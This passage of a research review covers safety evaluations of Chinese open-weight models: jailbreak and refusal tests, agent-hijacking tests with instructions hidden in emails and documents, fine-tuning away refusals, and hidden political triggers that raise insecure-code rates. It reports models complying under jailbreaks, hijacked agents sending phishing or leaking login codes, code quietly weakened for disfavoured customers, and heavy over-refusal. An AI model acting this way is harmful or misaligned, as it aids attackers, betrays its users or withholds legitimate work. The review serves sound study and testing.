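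ExploitBench is less vulnerable to this shortcut because the tester gives the model the repair anyway. But Japan's institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had recalled published material on the flaws or worked out the attacks itself. The Firefox exploits are somewhat better evidence that the model devised its own attacks, since nobody is likely to have published an attack on a flaw whose repair has not yet reached users.

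Contamination probably distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts individual scores. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code in the same way, so those models' scores are likely to be inflated too. The estimates of the lag would be badly wrong only if GLM-5.3 had memorised much more or much less than its rivals, and no evaluator has published a measurement of that difference.

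A model's familiarity with public code can also help a real attacker, because many companies run open-source software with known flaws they haven't fixed. It helps much less with finding a flaw nobody has noticed, since any version the model remembers will contain the same flaw. Tests that plant flaws in familiar code are therefore likely to exaggerate how well a model finds undiscovered flaws, even when they give a fair idea of how well it knows the software.

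### A competitor as evaluator

Anthropic's most damaging finding was that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they accepted that the model's abilities could also help defenders.

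Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it would gain if governments restricted open-weight releases or if customers became wary of them. It had also limited access to Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to catch up, so GLM-5.3 helps to justify that decision. OpenAI is in a similar position. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch within three days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art.

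However, few evaluators are as well equipped as Anthropic to assess GLM-5.3. Anthropic built Mythos and can run it without restrictions, so it could give both models the same tasks. Most academics and security firms can't make that comparison unless Anthropic lets them.

Anthropic also has conflicting interests. It reported that GLM-5.3, which is freely available, was almost as good at hacking as its own restricted model, scoring 12 per cent against 14. That result supports Anthropic's warnings about danger, but it is poor advertising, and a company that only wanted to run down a competitor would be unlikely to publish it. CAISI's estimate of the lag and the ExploitBench scores also support the result, so there is little reason to doubt it on grounds of bias.

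The findings on safeguards favour Anthropic much more, and other evaluators have only partly confirmed them. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, which also suggests weak safeguards. But Irregular did not measure how often a given technique turns a refusal into an answer, so its results cannot confirm or refute the figures of 64 to 100 per cent. The claim that the same techniques failed on Claude appears to rest on Anthropic's tests alone.

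That comparison isn't quite like with like either, because a safeguarded Claude model presumably has system-level safeguards, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only model-level ones. It reflects fairly well what an attacker would face with each model, but it is a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model to refuse.

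## Tests of refusals and resistance to attack

Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3's safeguards came from a kind of test that researchers have used for years. The tester sends a model harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, and counts how many it answers. The percentages depend heavily on how hard the tester tried to get past the refusals and on what counted as an answer, so results from different tests can be hard to compare.

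### How a refusal test works

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) built a test for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and describe it in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The test measures how well models resist jailbreaks. They tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that got an unsafe answer from at least two, which showed that the prompts could produce something harmful. From these, they favoured prompts that most models answered safely, because a jailbreak can only be tested on a model that would otherwise refuse. Two reviewers picked the final 264 prompts, 24 in each of 11 areas such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons.

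Each model answers a prompt in its original form and again after the testers have rewritten it with a known jailbreak. Maple and colleagues call the drop in safe answers the resilience gap:

resilience gap = % safe without a jailbreak − % safe with a jailbreak

Across eight open-weight models, 88.92 per cent of answers were safe without a jailbreak and 81.35 per cent were safe with one. The drop was about twice as large for violent crime, where unsafe answers rose from under 2 per cent to nearly 17 per cent.

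Answers are hard to grade because a model may condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it, or agree to help and say nothing useful. Maple and colleagues therefore give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most areas, they count an answer as unsafe if it gets a 2 on either scale. CAISI records how often a model fully complies and estimates how detailed an answer is from the share of relevant keywords it contains.

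Other language models usually do the grading, and they make mistakes. Measured against human labels, the MLCommons grader passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. The second error rate can't hold for the main test, where the unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 18.65 per cent. If the grader had wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers there, the unsafe rate would have been at least that high. The human-labelled answers may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The published error rates suggest that the grader is unreliable on difficult answers, but readers can't use them to correct the results.

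The grading standard can also change how models compare. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tried 250 prompts on each of several small, older models and graded the answers in three ways. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 62 per cent of the time if partly harmful ones counted, 9 per cent if only fully harmful ones did, and 40 per cent according to a grader that followed fixed rules. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 18, 0.4 and 41 per cent. Mistral's model therefore looked more than three times as bad as Meta's when partly harmful answers counted, but about the same under the fixed rules.

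### DeepSeek from R1 to V4-Pro

Some of the early outside results for DeepSeek and Mistral came from security firms. On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek's R1 had failed to block any of 50 jailbreak prompts, according to Fortune (2025). Other leading models blocked at least some. A model that answers all 50 would probably answer more than 93 per cent of similar prompts, so the test is large enough to show that R1 was very weak against this kind of attack. But the prompts ranged from misinformation to chemical recipes, so the test provides little evidence about any one danger.

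In May 2025, another security firm, Enkrypt AI, reported that Mistral's Pixtral models produced dangerous material far more often than leading closed models. Cisco and Enkrypt AI both sell products that protect AI systems, so alarming results help their sales.

CAISI, which had no product to sell, reached a similar result in September 2025. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges from the full report of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12 per cent for the American ones, apparently for requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects. These differences are large enough that fairly inaccurate grading would not erase them.

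By 2026 DeepSeek had a model that refused plain requests much more reliably than it resisted attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but with any of three jailbreaks it answered 98 to 100 per cent of requests in each area. Two of the jailbreaks succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time overall. A rate that precise probably requires more than 200 attempts, so the sample was likely much larger than Cisco's.

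The attacks needed little skill, and Struppek and colleagues estimate that preparing them took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. One of the three was a jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 that was circulating on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. DeepSeek either didn't know about it or didn't manage to train V4-Pro against it. V4-Pro was nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken as it was normally.

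### Academic comparisons in 2026

Maple and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their test, V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe answers less often with jailbreaks than without them. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B did the same.

Most of the conflict probably comes from averaging. Maple and colleagues report results over eleven jailbreaks, whose settings they had chosen by trying them on three older models, while Struppek and colleagues report three jailbreaks that worked on V4-Pro. If one of eleven jailbreaks always works on a model and the other ten never do, the average success rate is 9 per cent, but an attacker who knows which one to use succeeds every time. The average is a reasonable measure of how well a model resists attacks in general, but the best attack matters far more for judging what a determined person can get out of it.

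The two tests also used different requests. The MLCommons test includes requests for hateful and sexual content, to which models gave unsafe answers fairly often even without a jailbreak. A model can also do better under attack for reasons that have little to do with safety. It may fail to understand the rewritten request, or it may reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The grader may also have failed to recognise some harmful answers. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell which of these explanations is right.

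The Chinese developers also differ widely from one another. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to jailbreaks out of 100 and gives four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models between 98.7 and 99.5. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 90.2. DeepSeek's R1 scored 51.8, almost the same as the 51.4 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. DeepSeek had rated R1's own safety about level with GPT-4o's in *Nature*, and this result supports that rating.

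The differences grow when the attack adapts to the model's replies. Against one such attack, R1 scored 11 and GPT-4o scored 5, while GPT-5 scored 75 and the Qwen3.5 models scored 98 or 99. Alibaba published no results on dangerous capabilities for its flagship Qwen 3.5 Max, yet smaller models in the same series scored higher against this attack than any American model. A model could still score very high partly because it refuses too much, which a tester can detect only by including harmless requests.

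*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The scores cover manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, so they measure more than refusals. The researchers asked each question as published, in several rewordings, and inside a simulated deployment with invented documents and a conversation history.

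| Model | Original questions | Simulated deployment | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 91 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84 | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77 | 81 | 80 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76 | 72 | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 55 | 39 | 48 | 21 |

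The average leaves out the original questions, because the models may have seen them in training. The worst case takes each model's lowest score on each question. This is somewhat harsh, since random variation in a model's answers is enough to lower its score. But an attacker can try several wordings and keep the best answer, so the worst case is probably closer to real misuse.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did nearly as well as Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on the original questions but much worse in the simulated deployments. Testing it only on published questions would have missed most of its weakness. Mistral's models had the lowest averages of all 18, which agrees with the F that the Future of Life Institute gave the company for current harms. But GLM-5.2 finished ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a closed model.

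The rewordings are a weak point of this study. A human checker judged that 83 per cent of a sample of altered questions still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67 per cent of those on manipulation did. Some of the changes in score may therefore come from testing a different harm. That seems unlikely to explain DeepSeek's 20-point fall, because Claude and GLM-5.2 improved on questions altered in the same ways.

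### Why GLM-5.2 refused questions but not tasks

GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July 2026 tests than DeepSeek had the year before. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, whereas V4-Pro's answers had stayed useful under FAR.AI's jailbreaks. Public jailbreaks are not a very demanding test, though, and Anthropic later got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at least 64 per cent of the time.

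Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks. In these tasks, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused to continue or a filter blocked it, up to a maximum of 300.

The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model attempted every one, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

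SaferAI's result is consistent with CAISI's if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a harmful purpose. CAISI stated such a purpose in each of its hacking requests because much hacking work is legitimate. The ExploitBench tasks stated no harmful purpose, and SaferAI's were probably similar. If so, a person who wants help with an attack can leave out the purpose, which hardly counts as a jailbreak.

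Another possibility is that GLM-5.2 becomes less careful when it works as an agent, whatever the purpose. The results from Emmerson and colleagues are, at best, weak evidence against this. GLM-5.2 scored four points higher in their simulated deployments, which still stated the harmful request, than on the original questions. But those deployments consisted of invented background material and didn't require hundreds of steps of technical work.

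A year earlier, it was also fairly normal for American models to refuse no hacking tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused in their hacking tests and that o3, a closed model, refused 0.7 per cent of the time. Those models were much worse at hacking, so there was less reason to stop them. Z.ai's safeguards look like those of an American developer in 2025, but its model is far better at hacking than the American models were then.

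It isn't obvious that a model should refuse every such task, because a company checking its own software needs the same exploit as an attacker. Opus 4.7's refusals would have stopped both. A provider that hosts a model can check who the customer is and make exceptions. Z.ai can do that on its own service, but a downloaded copy can respond only to the wording of the request.

### What the biology results leave out

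CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the answers.

CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy. An answer full of the right technical terms gets a high score for detail even if its instructions would fail in a laboratory. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than American models to discuss sensitive biology, but not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

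To estimate that, a tester would also need to know whether the answers are correct and whether the same person could have found them elsewhere. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks provides a little of this information. Together, the two results suggest that the model knows a lot of biology and shares it fairly freely. But benchmark questions are very different from an experiment in which some people try to complete laboratory work with the model's help and others without it.

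Comparing a model's help with a web search matters because much sensitive biology is already public. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly released Swiss model, describes a manual check in which testers first judged whether the model's help with weapons scenarios was useful in principle, and then how much it added to what a quick web search would find. This is cruder than a controlled experiment, but it addresses the added risk, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

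### How hijacking tests work

Each scenario in a hijacking test has two tasks, an ordinary one from the user and a harmful one that an attacker has hidden in material the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task. NIST describes earlier CAISI experiments with AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including a bank and a travel service, and provides tools for the agent.

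For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private test that combined four attacker tasks with three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). For each of the 12 combinations, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, picked the one that worked best on the model, and measured its success on separate scenarios. Using separate scenarios matters because the best of 31 attacks will look stronger than it is on the examples used to choose it.

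In 2025 agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. The gap was also large in absolute terms. TechRepublic reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

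None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It lasted more rounds against CAISI's automated system for finding new attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran this test five times, with only one attacker task and one hiding place, so the results can support a rough ranking of the models but not a reliable success rate.

The automated attacks are still more informative, because developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which people invented their own attacks. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though some models were hijacked much more often than others, and the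 more capable models weren't always safer.

Attacks that beat the most resistant models in the contest often worked on weaker models too, but the reverse was much less common. An evaluator could therefore develop attacks on a well-defended closed model and try them on each new open-weight release, which would be a harder test than a list of public attacks. None of 31 known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which is reassuring for a company that wants the model to handle its email, but the company should expect a determined attacker to succeed more often.

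Open weights affect the risk of hijacking differently from the risk of misuse. A person who wants help with a crime has every reason to remove a model's refusals, but a company that uses the model as an assistant will want to keep its defences, so the released version is usually the right one to test for hijacking. However, an attacker can download the same weights and practise in private until an attack works.

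### The version tested and the version in use

GLM-5.2 comes in more than one version, and a test result applies only to the version tested. CAISI tested a version compressed to FP8, a format that saves memory by storing each number less precisely. CAISI checked its installation on science and mathematics but not on refusals, though there is no particular sign that compression changed them.

CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 or Kimi K2.6, because someone running the weights at home would have none. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters for particular subjects. Other testers handled filters differently.

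| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Downloaded weights, no added filters | Public services with their filters on |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek's own API | None |
| Maple and colleagues, October 2026 | Open-weight models hosted by Together AI | Open-weight models hosted by Together AI |

Struppek and colleagues tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, so any filters that DeepSeek ran around the model failed to stop the three jailbreaks. This makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's results as unfair to the hosted product. The finding doesn't extend to Z.ai's service, which could be much better protected than a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

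CAISI's choice is open to the same objection as Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude. Both compare a model without system-level safeguards to a service with them, so neither can show whose training was better. CAISI could have separated the effects of training and filters, because it already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without these safeguards for its capability tests, but it ran the refusal tests only on the versions with them.

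The usual reply is that this is how people use each model. That is convincing for misuse, because attackers choose the version they use. Even if nine in ten people reached GLM-5.2 through a well-filtered service, the tenth could still download it. The reply is weaker for a business that wants to build a product, because it can add its own filter to an open-weight model. Mistral has released one such filter, Shieldstral, which screens text and images. CAISI's result would understate the safety of a product with a filter added.

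Comparisons between open-weight models avoid the problem, and they suggest that training accounts for a good part of the differences. In the study by Emmerson and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored as well as the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, while V4 Pro scored 23 points lower on average. GLM-5.2 also did better than V4 and Kimi K2.6 in CAISI's tests, where none of the three had filters. Open release therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores of DeepSeek's and Mistral's models.

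Services with safeguards can fail too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can at least block these jailbreaks on their own servers once someone reports them.

### Why these results are a lower bound

CAISI's refusal results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on misuse because CAISI tried to get around the refusals only by changing the prompt. Someone with the weights can use the same prompts and also alter the model, so they should get at least as many answers as CAISI did. A good score, such as GLM-5.2's on malicious hacking requests, is therefore little assurance against someone who modifies the model or downloads a modified copy.

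An alarming score is much more informative than a reassuring one. If a simple prompt gets V4-Pro to answer nearly everything, an attacker doesn't need to modify the model, and a modified version could hardly comply more often.

The bound applies to how often a model answers, and two things can weaken it. A grader that wrongly flags safe answers raises the measured rate above the true one, as may have happened to some extent in the MLCommons test. Removing refusals could also damage a model's skill, so the attacker would get more answers but worse ones. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero and found that its general ability stayed about the same.

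### Testing a deliberately modified copy

Wallace and colleagues did their study for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They argue that refusal tests have a basic flaw for open-weight models, because the tests examine only the version the developer releases. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same argument and says developers should test the changes a malicious user could realistically make.

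OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI did not release the modified copies.

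Testing only the released version of a model can greatly understate its knowledge. One biology test asks for long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified copy beat the experts.

The modifications to gpt-oss made little difference in hacking, largely because the original model never refused and already had extensive training as an agent. The modified copy scored below o3 on every hacking test. In biology, it scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the others. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified copy did not reach the "High" level in either field.

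OpenAI also tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking on biology. On most of the tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Even the modified copy of gpt-oss was only about as good as Kimi K2 on hands-on know-how and only slightly better than R1-0528 at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was clearly better than all three on a new set of troubleshooting questions based on unpublished laboratory work.

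These figures probably understate what the Chinese models could do. Wallace and colleagues got past the models' refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts, but did not retrain them or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This may have made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in finding that rival models were just as capable. Because the uneven testing worked against that interest, the finding that similar biological ability was already freely available is fairly reliable.

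It is more debatable whether that finding justifies another release. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in danger can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also considering the absolute level of danger.

The pre-release tests of *Apertus 1.5* for help with weapons also included copies with the refusals removed. CAISI did not test such a copy of GLM-5.2, although the model's open weights would have allowed it. Repeating OpenAI's whole procedure would be expensive, but removing the refusals is the cheaper part, and many people have already done it to other models. Testing a copy of GLM-5.2 without refusals would probably add most in biology, where the model still refused some of CAISI's questions. The answers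 would also need grading for accuracy, because a copy that answers every question will get a perfect compliance score even if its answers are wrong.

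## Searches for hidden behaviour

Refusal tests show how a model responds to requests the tester has thought of. A model may also have a hidden trigger, an input feature that switches on behaviour that ordinary testing does not show. Someone could plant one, for instance by training a coding model to leave a security flaw in any program meant for a certain customer. A trigger can also arise by accident during training, and the developer may then not know about it.

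### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of the inputs it receives. One randomly chosen test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a hidden behaviour appears on one input in a million and a tester tries 10,000 inputs, the chance of seeing nothing is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million tests. A model with this behaviour that answered ten million requests a day would misbehave about ten times a day.

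Testers are even less likely to find hidden misbehaviour that is hard to recognise. For example, AI models often write insecure code by mistake, so a tester who once triggered a hidden tendency to write it would probably take the flawed program for another mistake.

Hidden behaviour is much easier to find if the tester can guess its trigger. In a matched-prompt test, the tester writes pairs of prompts that are identical except for the suspected trigger, then compares the two sets of answers. Because half the prompts contain the trigger, it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger comes up in ordinary use. If the trigger always works, a few pairs are enough. If it only raises the share of insecure programs from 19 to 27 per cent, the tester needs about 400 answers of each kind for a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The test can only find triggers that somebody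 has thought of.

With Chinese models, most testers have guessed politics.

### Questions on political topics

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. The ratio points to a real difference but doesn't show how large it is. It would be the same if the models echoed these narratives in 80 and 20 of every 100 answers, or in 4 and 1. The finding also depends on CAISI's judgement of which claims are misleading.

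*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that judgement by measuring how far a model's answers depart from those of a set of baseline models. The researchers wrote 100 questions on ten kinds of China-sensitive topic. DeepSeek-R1 departed from the baseline models in every category, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Both versions answered much like the baseline models on a comparison set of questions about other issues. Most of the baseline models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that a different choice could change the results.

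If Amazon was running the same weights, something in DeepSeek's own service must have caused at least part of the difference. Anyone who downloads the model would avoid that part, but other tests have found political restrictions in the weights as well. When the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1's weights with no outside filter, the model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that 89.8 per cent of one Qwen3.6 model's answers on sensitive topics were censored or followed the party line. Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a treatment for this. DeepSeek probably used both training and filters, so a model that gives frank answers about Tiananmen on a third-party host may still have been affected by the training in other ways.

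Some of the evidence comes from very small question sets. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each model ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2, from another Chinese developer, got about half right. Because Taiwan's status is disputed, a score of zero reflects a model's political position more than its accuracy. R1 also did worse than the older DeepSeek Chat, which scored five out of ten in Chinese. This is consistent with CNAS's claim that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model", but ten questions and one pair of models are weak evidence for it.

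These behaviours can survive further training by someone else. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the China Media Project examined a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. A tester who asked only about Chinese topics would have missed the softened criticism.

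The American models that CAISI used for comparison were not neutral either, though favouring some endorsers is a different fault from repeating false claims. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to score the same policies while changing only which government endorsed them. When the models had to justify the score briefly, GPT-5 gave policies an average of about 82 if the United States or the European Union endorsed them, 70 if China did and 66 if Russia did. Claude Sonnet showed an even wider gap. DeepSeek's model barely distinguished between endorsers when it gave only a number, but it did when it had to give reasons, which shows that a small change in the form of a question can reveal or hide a bias.

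### Matched prompts and insecure code

The best-known matched-prompt study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the firm tested whether R1 writes less secure code when a request mentions something politically sensitive but irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks, in areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. In one version, CrowdStrike told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The firm sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

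CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". It also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

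The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It is based on 250 answers, so chance could move it by five or six points either way. It also appears to be the largest of 121 results. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about six would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Several of the phrases with an effect concern subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is better evidence because chance would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

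The published comparison also changes two details at once. The baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, and software for industrial machinery may be harder to secure. A stricter comparison would use two prompts about an industrial control system, identical except that one places it in Tibet and the other gives no location.

Another language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. Its errors would matter a lot if it wrongly marked code as vulnerable more often when the code mentioned Tibet. If it made mistakes equally often with and without the trigger, they would make any real difference between the two look smaller.

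An apparent attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result, *gersonkroiz's shortform* on LessWrong, found no noticeable difference between two triggers and a control. But a commenter pointed out that 85 per cent of the code it tested was vulnerable even without a trigger. A trigger could not have raised that rate much, so the finding counts only slightly against CrowdStrike's.

Two later studies tested newer models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change.

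That conclusion depends heavily on Qwen3-Coder. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. If those runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers, each combination would have seven or eight, far too few to distinguish a 5 per cent rise from noise. Booz Allen also claims that the Chinese models refused every request to build tools for US agencies working on China-related subjects but accepted the same requests about Russia. However, its own chart shows that no model refused more than 80 per cent of the China-related tasks on average.

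Luria tested a smaller Qwen3-Coder model more carefully. The test compared a US defence contractor with a Chinese one, so only the nationality changed, and it counted a program as hackable only if a ready-made attack broke into it while it was running. Programs for the American contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable.

Each group had 190 programs. Whether that is enough to distinguish a 19 per cent increase from chance depends on the starting rate. If half the programs for the Chinese contractor were hackable, the increase would be 9.5 percentage points, and chance alone could produce a gap of about ten points. If four in five were hackable, the increase would be about 15 points, which chance would hardly ever produce.

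Of the models in these studies, the evidence is strongest against Qwen3-Coder, because two firms found the same tendency using different tasks and scoring methods. However, CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all sell security services or products, and nobody without a commercial interest has yet confirmed the effect.

### Intention or side effect

None of this shows that a developer taught a model to sabotage anyone, and CrowdStrike considers that unlikely. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that R1 came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations may then have affected the code R1 wrote.

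*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that training can have side effects of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models seemed well behaved on standard questions, whatever the mixture. When a system prompt mentioned coding, they gave harmful answers, and did so more often if they had been trained on more insecure code. Nobody had planted the coding prompt as a trigger. The result makes CrowdStrike's theory more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment runs in the opposite direction, from bad code to bad answers.

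Luria's attempted repair is more direct evidence. Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove its political alignment, and the difference between the code it wrote for American and Chinese customers disappeared. Telling the original model to write secure code had not removed that difference. If the two faults go away together, they probably have a common source. But Hirundo profits from this conclusion, and a gap measured on 190 programs per group could shrink by chance.

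The flaws look more like carelessness than sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 was asked to write payment software in PHP for a bank in Tibet and produced code that wasn't valid PHP. A saboteur would presumably write code that works, so that the customer would install it. Booz Allen found no backdoors in any model's code. Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which goes well beyond what either firm found.

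Accidental triggers need not involve politics. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that researchers at Peking University found a prompt that makes R1 produce output without end. The cause of a flaw makes little difference to a company whose software has it, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to treat the developer as negligent or hostile.

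### Looking inside the model

Open weights help most when researchers want to find out what causes a behaviour. They can read all of the model's written reasoning, record its internal activity, or change the weights and see what happens, and others can repeat the work. Hirundo has published its altered Qwen3-Coder, so sceptics can test whether the repair works.

Written reasoning is the easiest of these to use. Kimi K2.5 declined some of Booz Allen's requests with what looked like ordinary ethical caution, but its reasoning included a note that the group concerned was banned in China. R1's reasoning on Taiwan included the sentence "Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times." But reasoning does not reliably predict what a model will do next. In the Falun Gong tests, R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied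 only that it couldn't assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No filter was running, so the refusal had to come from the weights.

Evaluators who read a model's reasoning still need a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. Some newer methods look for suspicious differences between models without needing such a prompt. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a network that researchers train on the internal activity of two models as both process text. The crosscoder breaks this activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject or tendency. Some features belong to only one of the models, and researchers can find them without specifying in advance what the difference might be.

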